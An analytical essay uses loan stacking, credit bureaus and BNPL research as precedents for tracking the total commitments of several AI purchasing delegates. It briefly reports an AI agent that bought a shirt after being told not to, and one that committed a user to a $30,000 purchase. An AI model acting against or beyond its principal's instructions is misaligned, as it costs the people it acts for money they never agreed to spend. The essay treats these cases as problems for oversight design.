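# Loan stacking and credit bureaus as precedents for adding up what AI delegates commit to

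## Loan stacking, credit bureaus and AI delegates

Loan stacking is taking loans from two or more lenders close enough together that a later lender does not see the earlier loans. Each lender checks the borrower, decides they can afford the loan, and pays out. The borrower can then owe a total that none of the lenders would have approved. Credit bureaus collect loan records from lenders and sell lenders reports on borrowers, so that each lender can see what others have lent. Stacking happens when those reports are out of date or incomplete.

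A similar gap can arise when a person or company uses several AI systems from different suppliers to buy things and sign contracts. Each system can stay within its own spending limit while the total exceeds what the owner meant to spend. Lenders have worked on their version of this problem for more than a century, with mixed results.

American credit bureaus began in the late 1800s as lists of people who had failed to repay local merchants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, described the modern bureaus in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). By then the three nationwide bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each kept files on more than 200 million adults and received monthly data on over 1.3 billion accounts from about 10,000 firms. A file holds the borrower's identifying details, an entry for each account with its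 limit or original amount, balance and payment history, some public records such as bankruptcies, any debts in collection, and a list of who has looked at the file. It does not contain income or assets, which a lender has to learn from the applicant or from other documents. Lenders send in the account records, which is called furnishing and is voluntary in the United States.

### The path of one loan into a credit file

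Upstart, an American website that arranges personal loans from regulated financial institutions, publishes the steps of its application process. The applicant fills in a form in about five minutes, and Upstart checks their credit report with a soft inquiry, which other lenders usually cannot see and which does not affect the credit score. Most applicants for an unsecured loan get a decision at once, without sending further documents. If the applicant accepts the offer, Upstart makes a hard inquiry, which other lenders can see and which affects the score. Final approval depends on this second check.

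Upstart sends 99 percent of personal loan funds one business day after the borrower signs. In September 2025, according to Upstart, the transfer began on the same day for 75 percent of funded borrowers who signed before 2 p.m. Eastern time on a business day.

Only now does reporting to the credit bureaus begin, and it is much slower. Upstart says only that repayment information may reach the bureaus. Lenders that do report typically send data in monthly batches, as the CFPB described in 2012 and Experian's *How Often Is a Credit Report Updated?* confirms. Each lender picks its own day, and may pick a different day for each bureau. In Experian's example, a credit card company reports to Experian on the first of the month, to TransUnion on the tenth and to Equifax on the twentieth, so a lender that buys a single report can miss an account that another bureau already lists. A car loan taken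 out within the past 30 to 60 days may not be in the borrower's file yet, according to Experian's *Why Doesn’t My Auto Loan Show Up on My Credit Report?*, and some lenders never report.

Now let the same borrower apply to a second lender. What that lender can find depends on the moment.

| When the borrower applies to the second lender | What the second lender finds in the credit report |
|---|---|
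| After the first lender's soft inquiry, before its hard inquiry | Usually nothing about the first loan |
| After the hard inquiry has reached the file, before the first lender furnishes the loan | A dated credit check, with no sign of whether a loan followed or how large it was |
| After the first lender has furnished the loan and the bureau has filed it | The loan, its original amount and its balance |
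| At any time, if the first lender makes only soft inquiries and never furnishes | Usually nothing |

The CFPB wrote in 2012 that only hard inquiries appear in the reports that creditors obtain. But according to TransUnion's *Hard vs Soft Inquiries*, firms in the same industry, or users of the same product, can see some of one another's soft inquiries. For example, insurers can see checks by other insurers.

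A second lender can easily read too much into a hard inquiry, which shows only that the borrower applied to another lender. That lender may have refused, the borrower may have turned the offer down, or the borrower may now owe $20,000.

Lenders decide largely on ratios that are accurate only if they include all of a borrower's debt. Harding (2016), in *Stacking, the Invisible Threat in Online Lending*, a post on Experian's website, warned that debt-to-income ratios become unreliable when a business takes several online loans at once. Suppose a consumer earns $4,000 a month and already pays $800 a month on old debts. Three lenders each consider a loan that would add $400 a month. Each lender adds its own loan's payment to the debts it knows about, correctly calculates a total of $1,200, or 30 percent of income, and approves the loan. If the borrower takes all three loans, the payments total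 $2,000, or 50 percent of income.

### What counts as stacking

Sources define loan stacking differently, which affects any figure on it. *What Is Loan Stacking?*, a guide from the online lender SoFi, emphasizes speed, describing stacking as taking out several loans in a short time for a large amount of money. Equifax's *How Loan Stacking Can Impact Lenders and Consumers* (2026) includes intent, defining a stacker as someone who borrows from several lenders at once without meaning to pay. The CFPB's *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt* (2025) examined buy now, pay later (BNPL) loans, which are short loans that shops offer at checkout and borrowers repay in about four instalments. It counted anyone with two or more such loans outstanding at different lenders, regardless of how quickly they borrowed or whether they meant to pay. An earlier CFPB description, which the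 law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor reproduced, treated stacking as the risk that such a borrower cannot pay.

A definition of loan stacking based on what the later lender can see is narrower than the CFPB's count and wider than Equifax's. It leaves out intent and depends on something a shared record could change. For BNPL, it covers nearly the same loans as the CFPB's count, because BNPL lenders have generally made only soft inquiries and have not reported their loans to credit bureaus.

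A borrower who compares offers may leave the same trail of inquiries as a loan stacker but takes only one loan. Lenders cannot always tell the two apart in time. Experian (2017) advised business lenders that many hard inquiries often mean the owner is shopping for loans, and that this can indicate stacking. Scoring models limit the effect of comparison shopping on credit scores. TransUnion explains that several mortgage applications within a short window, 14 days in one widely used model, will probably count as a single inquiry.

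Like loan stacking, refinancing involves a second loan soon after a first, but the second loan pays off the first, so the debts do not add up in the same way. The distinction is less clear when a lender sells an additional loan as debt consolidation and the old debt stays in place. Someone with a mortgage and a car loan has not stacked loans if the mortgage was in their credit file when the car lender checked it.

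Stacking and fraud overlap, but not all stacking is fraudulent. Equifax describes a case that is both, in which people open accounts with several mobile carriers at once and collect a financed phone from each, never intending to pay. A 2016 post on a trade site, deBanked's *More Loans, More Fraud?*, quoted the view that "only some forms of loan stacking are fraudulent", and Harding wrote of stacking "whether intentional on the part of the small business or not".

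Three borrowers show where the definition bites.

Suppose a borrower takes $10,000 from one lender on Monday and applies to another on Tuesday, leaving the Monday loan off the form. The second lender finds no record of that loan and lends the money. This is loan stacking by every definition except perhaps Equifax's, which may not cover a borrower who intends to repay. NerdWallet's *Should You Use Loan Stacking to Fund Your Business?* calls the practice legal but warns that a business that fails to disclose its other loans or applications may breach its loan agreement.

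The second borrower does the same but tells the Tuesday lender about Monday's loan. The lender can now add the two loans together without the bureau's help. If it lends anyway, it has taken a risk it could see. Many people in the industry would still call this stacking. It isn't stacking if the term is defined by whether the lender can see the other loans, provided the borrower discloses all of them. A borrower who holds three loans but admits to only one has stacked the other two. Disclosure can also go out of date. Someone who applies to two lenders on the same morning can truthfully tell both that they have no other loans, then sign with both that afternoon.

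The third borrower buys shoes, a coat and a phone case in one week and accepts a different lender's instalment plan at each checkout. Nobody asks about the other plans, and the borrower does not think of them as one debt or expect a later lender to add them up. The borrower has not lied or schemed, but this is still stacking because the second and third lenders could not see the earlier plans. Of the three cases, this one is closest to what can happen with AI systems, and a remedy aimed at dishonest applicants would miss it.

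### The Reuters investigation of June 2016

Stacking drew wide notice in the United States when online lending was young and growing fast. The sector had made $18 billion of loans in the year before Reuters published *This Is the Latest Threat to Online Lenders* (2016). Lending executives and investors told Reuters that many online lenders had failed to detect multiple loans to the same borrower, and blamed three habits.

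Hurried, automated underwriting, with decisions sometimes made within 24 hours, contributed to loan stacking. So did soft inquiries. OnDeck, which lent to small businesses, said it made only soft inquiries. LendingClub and Prosper, two of the largest online lenders, also made a hard inquiry, but not until just before they paid out the loan. Gilles Gade, the head of a bank that invested in such platforms, objected that by then the borrower might already have other loans, because a hard inquiry could take about 30 days to show up on a credit report. That figure is one executive's claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Experian's current guidance that a hard inquiry appears "soon after you apply".

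The last habit was inconsistent reporting of loans to credit bureaus. Prosper, Avant and LendingClub said they reported to all three big bureaus at least monthly. But a spokeswoman for another lender, LendUp, said that not all lenders reported, and Experian had written that a "significant number" did not.

The story centred on Edward Hanson, 55, the owner of Ella's Wood Fire Pizza, who had begun stacking about five years earlier to keep his business going. "You take out another one to help you pay for the first," he told Reuters. Doug Naidus, the chief executive of World Business Lenders, described the general pattern as "the fifth stack pays the fourth stack". Hanson said he already had loans from a variety of online lenders when OnDeck and a competitor, Kabbage, approved him. OnDeck turned him down a year after its first loan because he had taken on more loans while repaying. He then went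 to World Business Lenders, where he paid 39 percent interest and put up his house as collateral. The lender said its loan had cut his payments from 44 percent of the business's revenue to 12 percent by stretching them over a longer term.

Hidden loans are only part of Hanson's story. When he applied to OnDeck in August 2014, the company knew of at least one earlier loan and made its repayment a condition of the new one, so that first OnDeck loan was partly a refinancing. Some of his trouble came from lenders who would lend to a man already in debt, and better records alone would not have stopped them. Reuters found that merchant cash advance firms, which advance money against a business's expected revenue, sought out such borrowers by searching databases of existing business loans, then tried to sell them another loan.

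The investigation is good evidence of how loan stacking works but weak evidence of how widespread it is. It relies on interviews with people in the trade, some of them unnamed and several with money at stake, and it does not count stacked loans. LendingClub and Avant played down the danger. Blue Elephant Capital Management, an investment firm, said stacking was one reason it thought loan quality had worsened the previous summer, but that is an investor's opinion rather than a measurement.

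It is also ten years old. By 2016, OnDeck had already begun to monitor borrowers more often and had joined a data-sharing exchange for small-business lenders, and LoanDepot had started to ask for months of bank statements. Bureaus now sell faster tools. TransUnion offers lenders a count of a person's hard inquiries and newly opened accounts that includes the current day. This is the sellers' own account, but the service would directly address the weakness of 2016.

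The weakness remains. Equifax's *Why Choose Loan Stacking Intercept?*, a page written for Canadian car dealers, still identifies the gap between loan approval and the update of the credit file as the critical window. In buy now, pay later (BNPL) lending, about a third of 2022 borrowers had loans at several firms at once at some point that year, and most of the loans never reached the credit records.

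### From borrowers to AI delegates

An AI delegate is an AI system with authority to negotiate, buy or contract for a person or organisation, called the principal. The company that supplies and runs the delegate is its vendor, and the other party to a deal, such as a shop, hotel or lender, is the counterparty. A commitment is any act that obliges the principal to pay or perform, now or later. The principal's exposure is the total it could owe or lose on all outstanding commitments.

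Suppose the owner of a small design studio wants to exhibit at a trade fair and plans to spend $1,000 in total. She uses three delegates from three vendors, one to book travel, one to order printed material and one to buy advertising. Each vendor asks her to set a spending cap, and she enters $600 each time because she doesn't know which part will cost the most.

The travel delegate reserves a hotel for $520, payable on arrival. The printing delegate places an order for $450, with 30 days to pay. The advertising delegate signs a three-month contract at $190 a month, or $570. Each delegate has stayed within its cap, but the studio's total exposure is $1,540, $540 more than she intended. The caps would have allowed $1,800. Her bank balance shows little of this on the day of the last deal, because only the first $190 advertising payment has left the account.

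Her $1,000 is an aggregate limit, meaning it caps her total exposure across all three delegates. None of the three vendors has a place to enter it or a way to enforce it. If one vendor ran all three delegates, it could keep a running total. With separate vendors and no shared record, the limit is guaranteed only if the delegates' individual caps add up to $1,000 or less, such as $333 each. With a $333 cap, the travel delegate could not book a $520 hotel even if the other two had spent nothing.

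The studio owner is more like the shopper with three instalment plans than the borrower who leaves a loan off the form. She concealed nothing and every check gave the correct result, but no vendor could see the other commitments. She may know less about what she has committed to than the shopper, who made each purchase herself. To stop the last delegate before the total passed $1,000, the vendors would have needed a way to recognise her as the same principal, learn of the other two commitments in time, and act on the total. Credit bureaus and loan registers have tried to do all three for borrowers. The remaining questions are how well they succeeded and how much of what they built would work for her.

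## How common stacked loans are and whom they harm

The best count of stacked loans covers only one product, buy now, pay later (BNPL), and runs only through the end of 2022. No single lender or bureau can see all the loans, which makes stacking both possible and hard to count. For its January 2025 study, the CFPB used its legal powers to obtain loan records from six large BNPL firms (Affirm, Afterpay, Klarna, PayPal, Sezzle and Zip) and combined them.

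### Overlapping plans at six firms

The firms supplied about 145 million applications made from 2017 through 2022, roughly 16 percent of all they had received. They all selected customers born on the same few days of the month, so anyone in one firm's sample was also in the sample of every other firm they had used. If each firm had drawn its own random sample, a person who borrowed from three firms would often have appeared in only one of the samples.

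The records had no names, so the CFPB's researchers used probabilistic matching, which treats two records as belonging to the same person when enough details agree. They also linked the loans to credit records from one of the three nationwide bureaus, using a sample of about 520,000 adults in each year.

A typical loan in the study lasts six weeks. The borrower pays a quarter of the price at checkout and the rest in three payments two weeks apart. The CFPB therefore counted two loans as simultaneous if the second began within 42 days of the first. This rule is slightly broad, because it includes borrowers who paid off one loan early and then opened another within 42 days of the first, as well as borrowers whose loans overlapped by only a day.

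By this measure, about 63 percent of BNPL borrowers had simultaneous loans at some point in 2022, and 33 percent had them at different firms. Only the 33 percent had stacked their loans in the sense used here, because BNPL firms could not see one another's loans. The other 30 percent had overlapping loans from a single firm, which could add up its own lending. The figures for 2021 were nearly the same.

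All of these people had overlapping loans at least once in the year, but for many of them the overlap was probably short. The median borrower took four loans in 2022 and had an average of 0.4 loans outstanding per day. Heavy users, whom the CFPB defined as people taking more than twelve loans in the year, made up a fifth of borrowers. The median heavy user took 23 loans and had between two and three outstanding on an average day.

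The CFPB thought it had probably undercounted the people who borrow from several firms at once. One of the six firms, with about 19 percent of the transactions, did not supply enough information for the researchers to match its loans to credit records. The number of stackers is therefore too low, because someone with one plan at that firm and one elsewhere appears to have only one. The percentage is probably too low as well, but this is less certain because the missing firm must also have had customers who used no other, and including them would increase the total number of borrowers. The study also leaves out BNPL lenders beyond the six and instalment loans that charge interest.

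The CFPB's estimate that 3.5 percent of adults with a credit record had simultaneous loans at different firms seems too low. It also estimated that 21 percent of those adults used BNPL in 2022. If a third of those users had simultaneous loans at different firms, the figure would be 7 percent, which fits better with the rest of the study. The gap seems to arise because the researchers could link only some BNPL customers to a credit record. They corrected for this in the 21 percent estimate but apparently not in the 3.5 percent one.

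Many of these borrowers may not have meant to use more than one lender. Shops partner with particular BNPL firms, so a checkout page offers only a few of them, sometimes just one. The shopper with the shoes, coat and phone case could have ended up with three lenders for this reason alone. The CFPB offered two other explanations. The services are so similar that shoppers have little reason to stay with one, and some people want more credit than a single firm will give them. Its data cannot separate these explanations, and only in the last do borrowers seek another lender in order to owe more.

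Merchant partnerships may matter less now because some BNPL firms issue virtual cards. These let customers borrow at practically any shop, according to *A Loan in Every Cart* (2026) by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers. The cards could reduce stacking by letting a shopper use one firm everywhere, or increase it by letting a shopper who reaches one firm's limit switch to another firm's card at the same shop.

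Nobody seems to have repeated the cross-firm count for a later year, and the market has grown a great deal since. *Americans are using buy now, pay later more than ever* (Morga, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that Americans spent more than $160 billion through BNPL in 2025. Plans with four payments made up about half of that, and their use had grown by nearly 80 percent since 2023. Protect Borrowers put interest-bearing loans, which the CFPB left out, at 37 percent of BNPL lending in 2025, more than double their share in 2021.

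The CFPB published newer data in December 2025, but these cannot update the 33 percent. The credit-scoring company FICO explains in *Modernizing Credit Scoring for the BNPL Era* that the CFPB counted 53.6 million users in 2023 by adding up each lender's customers without tracking people across lenders, so someone with accounts at two firms may be counted twice. The closest current figure is from a survey by the payments news site PYMNTS, *74% of BNPL Users Choose More Than One Provider* (2026). But a person can use several providers over time without owing two of them at once, so the 74 percent is not comparable with the CFPB's 33 percent and doesn't show that stacking has doubled.

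### Older figures on personal loans

For personal loans from online lenders, the available figures are older and thinner. They come from TransUnion, as deBanked quoted them in December 2016.

In a 2015 study of online lenders, TransUnion attributed $39 million of $497 million in charge-offs (debts the lenders no longer expected to collect), or just under 8 percent, to stacked loans. To tell whether stacked loans were riskier than others, we would also need to know their share of the money lent. If that share was 8 percent, they failed at about the same rate as other loans, but if it was 2 percent, they failed at about four times the average rate.

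TransUnion also found that fraudsters turned up four times as often among borrowers who took a second loan within 15 days, and ten times as often among those who took a third. The share of these borrowers who are fraudsters again depends on the starting rate. If one ordinary borrower in 200 is a fraudster, so is one in 50 of those who quickly take a second loan, and a lender that refused them all would turn away 49 honest customers for every fraudster.

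TransUnion's most useful figure may be that, on average, 4.5 percent of borrowers took out more than one personal loan on the same day. A lender could not have learned from monthly reporting about a loan made that morning. But all these figures are more than ten years old, from when the industry was young, and TransUnion had an interest in the problem because it sells lenders tools for spotting such borrowers.

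### What a second loan costs the first lender

Some stacked loans fail, but they might have failed anyway. Economists still have reason to expect that stacking makes defaults more likely. More debt can make a borrower less likely to repay any of it, and a lender that adds to the debt bears only part of the extra risk.

Suppose a borrower owes one lender $10,000 and has a 5 percent chance of defaulting. If the lender recovers nothing after a default, its expected loss is $500. The borrower then borrows another $10,000 from a second lender, which raises the chance of default on both debts to 15 percent. The first lender's expected loss is now $1,500. The second lender can charge enough to cover the risk on its own loan, but it does not compensate the first lender for the added $1,000 of expected loss, and the first lender has already priced its loan.

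Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on someone outside the deal. Green and Liu (2021), in *A dynamic theory of multiple borrowing*, worked out how it affects the terms lenders offer. In their model, an entrepreneur meets lenders one at a time. She cannot commit to borrowing from only one of them or sign a contract whose terms depend on later loans.

Their reasoning applies to the borrower in the example, if we leave out profit and the cost of funds. With an 85 percent chance of repayment, a promise of $10,000 is worth $8,500 to the second lender, so it will lend up to that amount. The first lender would lend only up to $7,500 for the same promise. Its two claims together would be worth $17,000 (85 percent of $20,000), which is $7,500 more than the $9,500 its original claim was worth when the borrower had no other debt. The second lender can therefore outbid the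 first by $1,000, which is exactly how much value the original loan loses.

In Green and Liu's notation, *p*(*D*) is the probability that a borrower repays a total debt of *D*. A new lender values one more dollar of promised repayment at *p*(*D*). The existing lender values it at *p*(*D*) + *p*′(*D*)*D*, where *p*′(*D*) is negative because the probability of repayment falls as the debt grows. The new lender ignores the term *p*′(*D*)*D* because someone else made the earlier loans.

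Experienced lenders will expect the later borrowing. In Green and Liu's equilibrium, each lender charges for it in advance, so lenders break even and the borrower bears the cost. The table shows the outcomes of the same two $10,000 promises under different assumptions about what the lenders know.

| What the lenders know | First lender pays out | Second lender pays out | Who bears the cost, on average |
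|---|---|---|---|
| There is only one loan | $9,500 | Nothing | Nobody |
| The second lender sees the first loan, but the first lender did not expect another | $9,500 | $8,500 | The first lender, which loses $1,000 |
| Neither lender sees or expects the other's loan | $9,500 | $9,500 | Both lenders, which lose $1,000 each |
| Both lenders expect both loans | $8,500 | $8,500 | The borrower, who receives $17,000 for promising $20,000 |

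If the second lender cannot see the first loan, it also misjudges its own risk, which adds a further loss. If it could see the first loan, it would pay out $1,000 less and break even. The first lender would still lose $1,000 unless the second lender saw the record and refused to lend. Green and Liu's lenders can see all the earlier loans, but the harm still occurs because the entrepreneur has no way to commit herself in advance.

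Loan stacking also costs people who never take a second loan. If the first lender cannot tell which customers will borrow again, it has to charge all of them for the risk.

Bizer and DeMarzo (1992) had earlier reached a similar result by modeling a borrower who makes less effort to repay as the debt grows. Interest rates, borrowing and default were all higher than in a market with only one lender, even though the lenders anticipated the later loans. Bizer and DeMarzo's borrower eventually has enough credit and stops, but Green and Liu's entrepreneur always gains from one more loan. As a result, in Green and Liu's model, a business with a very productive project has the strongest reason to keep borrowing, so lenders charge it more, and it can end up raising less money than a worse business. Adding lenders can make this problem worse.

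### A credit score cutoff in Mexico

The theory doesn't establish how large the harm is. The benefits could even outweigh it, since a new loan can help a borrower keep up with old ones. Comparing people who took a second loan with people who did not would be a poor way to measure the harm, because those who seek more credit may already be in financial trouble.

*The Extension of Credit with Nonexclusive Contracts and Sequential Banking Externalities* (De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira, 2023) makes a better comparison, using credit card applications to a large bank. The bank refused almost everyone whose credit score fell below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 700, applicants who score 699 and 701 are nearly alike, but only the one with 701 has a real chance of getting the card. If default on applicants' earlier loans jumps at the cutoff, the new card is the likely cause. Economists call this method a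 regression discontinuity design.

De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira's *Sequential Banking* (2017), an earlier version of the paper they revised in 2019, describes the bank as one of the largest in Mexico. The bank used a cutoff of 700 until April 2011, then lowered it to 670 from June to November of that year to reach more people. The chance of approval rose by about 45 percentage points at each cutoff, from close to zero. A new card had an average limit of about 16,000 pesos, then worth $960, which was more than the applicants' average monthly income. The researchers used credit bureau data to follow each applicant's formal loans at every lender for at least 18 months.

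Fewer than half of the applicants just above a cutoff received the card, so the researchers scaled up the jump in default to estimate the effect on those who did. They also checked that applicants on either side of the cutoff had similar incomes, debts and repayment histories, and that applicants had not bunched just above it, as they would have if they could raise their scores enough to pass.

According to the published paper, the extra credit line reduced default on earlier loans by 5.9 percentage points among borrowers with high scores but raised it by 19 points among borrowers with low scores. In the paper's 2019 version, about 20 percent of applicants just below the lower cutoff defaulted on a card they already had, so a 19-point increase nearly doubles the rate.

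High-score borrowers used the new credit to smooth payments on their existing loans, so that a bad month did not become a default, while low-score borrowers increased their total debt. In the 2019 version, the harm was much clearer after 18 months than after six.

The two cutoffs were only 30 credit-score points apart. When the researchers pooled the two groups in the 2019 version, they could not distinguish the overall effect on default from zero. So a study that reported only the average effect across all borrowers could have missed serious harm to some of them.

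The new cards also hurt borrowers and the bank that issued them. A default in Mexico took close to 100 points off a borrower's credit score and made new loans much harder to get. The bank raised its credit score cutoff to 680 at the end of 2011, and told the researchers it had done so because the lower-scoring customers were unprofitable.

This study is the strongest evidence that one lender's loan can make another lender's loan fail, but it is not evidence about hidden loans. The Mexican bank bought a score based on each applicant's credit history and rejected anyone who had no history at the bureau. Its customers borrowed openly, often many months after their previous loan. The harm to earlier lenders therefore arose even though the later lender could consult a credit bureau, as Green and Liu's model would predict. We cannot tell from the study how much worse the harm would have been without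 a bureau. The estimates also apply only to people near the cutoffs, and to a credit line far larger than most BNPL plans.

Earlier lenders had little room to respond in Mexico, where the law stopped them from cancelling a loan or raising its interest rate because the customer had failed to pay someone else. Lenders can respond when they are free to refuse new credit. *On the Nonexclusivity of Loan Contracts*, a study of lending to firms, reports that when a firm that had borrowed from only one bank took a visible loan elsewhere, the original bank became less willing to lend to it. The bank's willingness fell more when the outside loan was larger, and less when the bank's own loans kept their priority for repayment.

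### Which lender goes unpaid

In the worked example, both lenders faced the same 15 percent risk, but real borrowers in trouble often pay one lender and stop paying another. *Competing for Loan Informal Seniority* (Martins, Ricca and Taburet, 2025) studies this in Brazil, where the central bank's credit register links each borrower to their loans at all banks.

The researchers looked at people who had been up to date on all their credit cards and then missed a payment on at least one. Six months later, 46 percent of them were in default on at least one card, meaning more than 90 days late. Among defaulters with cards from two or more institutions, only 16 percent had defaulted on all of them.

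Although some of these borrowers may have lacked the money for their largest debt, many defaulted on cards that made up less than half of their total card balance, which suggests they could have paid those cards but chose to pay others. Martins and colleagues call a lender's place in this unwritten order of repayment its "informal seniority".

Borrowers were 5 percent more likely to repay the cards with the highest limits and 15 percent more likely to repay cards from financial technology companies. They were also more likely to repay a card from a bank that had given them a mortgage (10 percent) or a car loan (5 percent), but not from one that had given them a personal loan. Default was far more common on cards with no credit left. These are correlations, but a plausible motive could explain them. When a borrower defaulted on one card, the other banks generally left their limits in place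 as long as the borrower kept paying them. A borrower short of money could therefore keep a usable card by paying it, and lost little more by defaulting on one that had no credit left.

A later lender can therefore hurt an earlier one both by adding to the borrower's debt and by being repaid first. The Mexican data partly fit this. In the 2019 version of their paper, De Giorgi and colleagues found that borrowers were about 10 percent more likely to default on their oldest loans and 20 percent less likely to default on loans backed by collateral.

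Martins and colleagues also tried to measure how much a new card lender raises the risk of default. They used a Brazilian custom in which a firm chooses one bank to pay its workers' wages. When a firm switched banks, workers who were new to the chosen bank became more likely to get a card from it. The study compared them with colleagues who were already the bank's customers. The workers new to the bank gained an average of 0.11 card lenders, and their default rate rose by 1.1 percentage points. Dividing the rise in defaults by the rise in lenders gives an increase of 10 percentage points for each new lender.

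That number is in the same direction as the Mexican result for low-score borrowers, but it is much less reliable. Only 163 of the 2,864 newly exposed workers, or 5.7 percent, ever used a card from the new bank. The estimate therefore comes from dividing one small difference by another, and it assumes that the switch affected default only through new cards. However, defaults rose sooner and more sharply among the 163, which makes the result more credible.

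### When several loans do little harm

A borrower can have several loans without having too much debt. The average BNPL purchase in the CFPB's matched sample was $142, and borrowers usually pay a quarter at checkout, which leaves a loan of about $107. Two overlapping loans of that size would leave the borrower owing a little over $200. In months when they used BNPL, borrowers had on average about $22,000 of unsecured debt (debt without collateral, such as credit cards and student loans). BNPL purchases accounted for $242 of this.

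BNPL plans matter more to some borrowers than those averages show. The CFPB also calculated BNPL's share of each person's unsecured debt and then averaged the shares. The average was 17 percent in the months when people used BNPL, and 28 percent among people aged 18 to 24, who owe less on other loans.

Borrowing from several lenders also has advantages. Martins and colleagues point out that it lets people shop for the best product each time and keeps them from being stuck with one bank. High-score borrowers in Mexico paid more reliably when they received an extra card. A rule against second loans would have hurt them and some of their existing lenders.

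The low default rate on BNPL loans is the best argument that small stacked loans do little damage. In 2022, borrowers defaulted on 1.9 percent of their BNPL loans, while BNPL borrowers who also had credit cards defaulted on 8.7 percent of the cards. The CFPB's next report, covered in American Banker's *BNPL growing as charge-offs and late fees decline*, showed charge-offs and late fees falling while BNPL lending grew, which also suggests little damage, at least to the lenders.

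However, the CFPB attributed the gap in default rates between BNPL and credit cards at least partly to automatic repayment. Most BNPL firms require customers to link a bank account, debit card or credit card, and collect each instalment from it automatically. A low default rate therefore shows that firms got their money, but it is weak evidence that borrowers could easily spare it. If the instalment is charged to a credit card, the borrower now owes the card issuer instead. If it comes out of a bank account just before the rent is due, the borrower may pay the rent late.

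Automatic repayment may also give BNPL lenders something like the informal seniority that Martins and colleagues found in Brazil, putting them ahead of any creditor who has to wait for the borrower to send a payment. That could explain the gap between the 1.9 percent and the 8.7 percent, but so could the loans' small size and six-week terms. The CFPB warned against inferring causation from such comparisons. BNPL users did owe more on their credit cards than similar people who did not use it, but their card balances had been rising for a year before their first BNPL loan.

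The CFPB's default rate also leaves out delays shorter than 120 days, which can still bring a fee. The bureau counted a loan as defaulted only once a payment was at least that late, and it had no data on shorter delays. In a survey by the loan marketplace LendingTree, 72 percent of people who had paid a BNPL instalment late said their most recent late payment was about a week late or less.

Heavy users of BNPL defaulted less than occasional users, but the figures don't show whether borrowing from several firms at once raises the risk of default. Among people with the lowest credit scores, whom the CFPB classed as deep subprime, heavy users defaulted on 2.1 percent of their loans in 2022 and occasional users on 6.8 percent. Heavy users also defaulted less in every other score group. But a firm that checks past repayment before it lends again will stop lending to people who default, so they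 never become heavy users. The comparison also ignores how many firms a person borrowed from. A heavy user might have taken every loan from one firm, which could see them all. Settling the question would require comparing the default rate of people with overlapping loans at different firms with that of similar people who had the same total debt at one firm. The CFPB did not report that comparison.

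The evidence that additional borrowing does harm is good for large credit lines given to people already close to their limit, and weak for a couple of small shopping plans. BNPL falls between these cases. About 61 percent of its loans in 2021 and 2022 went to people with subprime or deep subprime scores, who may resemble the Mexican borrowers that an extra card pushed into default. But the Mexican cards had limits averaging $960, about nine times the size of a typical BNPL loan.

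The borrower's total debt and ability to repay are therefore better measures of danger than the number of loans or lenders, but stacking hides the total. Likewise, the studio owner could safely have five AI delegates if their commitments totaled $700, but two would be too many if each committed her to $600.

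## Protecting lenders and protecting a principal are different problems

The case for copying credit bureaus rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Several parties deal with the same person without seeing one another's commitments.
2. The harm comes from the total, not from any single commitment.
3. A shared record would reveal the total.
4. Whoever sees the total will stop.

If all four assumptions held for AI delegates, something like a credit bureau could have protected the owner of the design studio, who wanted to spend $1,000 and ended up with $1,540 of commitments. The first three hold, with some changes. The fourth, that whoever sees the total will stop, is the weakest. A lender turns away an overextended borrower to protect its own money, but a merchant who has been paid in full has no such reason to refuse a sale.

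### Hidden commitments and a harmful total

The studio's vendors cannot see one another's deals, and the merchants see even less. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but "each company can verify only the part it sees."

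The studio owner could see more than any of these companies, because every deal is hers. Borrowers also know about all their own loans, but a borrower who wants more credit may have a reason to hide them. The studio owner would gladly show her commitments to anyone who could stop her from overspending. But the confirmations come from three different places, and only after each delegate has committed her.

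Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated how separate caps can fail to control a total. Their imaginary organisation had fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and was willing to put $250,000 of unrecoverable money at risk in a day. A price alert gave every agent a reason to buy at once. Each purchase passed its own check, yet the organisation exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The total stayed within the limit with ten agents but rose to 48 times the limit with a thousand. These multiples depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often agents buy and how much money comes back, so they don't measure how common the problem is.

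Some harm comes from a single commitment. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a startup founder, Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. A spending cap on that one agent would have been enough to prevent this. A total can also miss harm, because two delegates that each book a hotel for the same night waste the principal's money even if she is still within her limit.

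### What the record would have to contain

A credit file doesn't have to include a limit, because each lender applies its own. A record that protects a principal has to include the principal's limit, or at least reach someone who knows it. The $1,000 limit in the studio owner's plan is her private decision, and no merchant could work it out from her debts.

The studio owner's commitments are also harder to add up than loans. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract lead to very different losses. Suppose she can cancel the $520 hotel booking for free but cannot get out of the $570 advertising contract. She owes $1,090 if she keeps both, but is sure to lose only $570 if she changes her mind. She could cap the full amount, which is simple and cautious, or cap only the amount she could not recover, which someone would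 have to estimate.

The simulated organisation's shared ledger used an estimate of how much each purchase could lose. It charged each purchase at 52 percent of its price, an amount the actual loss would exceed only one time in twenty, and blocked any purchase that would have taken the total charges over $250,000. Every run with correct charges stayed within the limit. But Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that losses could exceed what the ledger had allowed for if someone mislabelled the type of purchase, or if one event made many purchases go wrong together.

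Better records at each vendor would not solve this. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the records of different companies. The studio owner could have a complete log at each of three vendors, with nobody adding up the commitments recorded in them.

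### Why a paid merchant has little reason to refuse

Now suppose the record exists and every merchant can read it. The advertising seller sees that the studio owner has a limit of $1,000 and has already committed $970 to the hotel and the printer. Her delegate offers to sign the $570 contract. Would the seller turn it down?

The merchant cash advance firms in the Reuters investigation showed that lenders do not always stop lending when they see a borrower's total debt. But a lender at least has its own money at stake, and usually more of it as the borrower's debts grow, while a seller's stake depends on when it gets paid.

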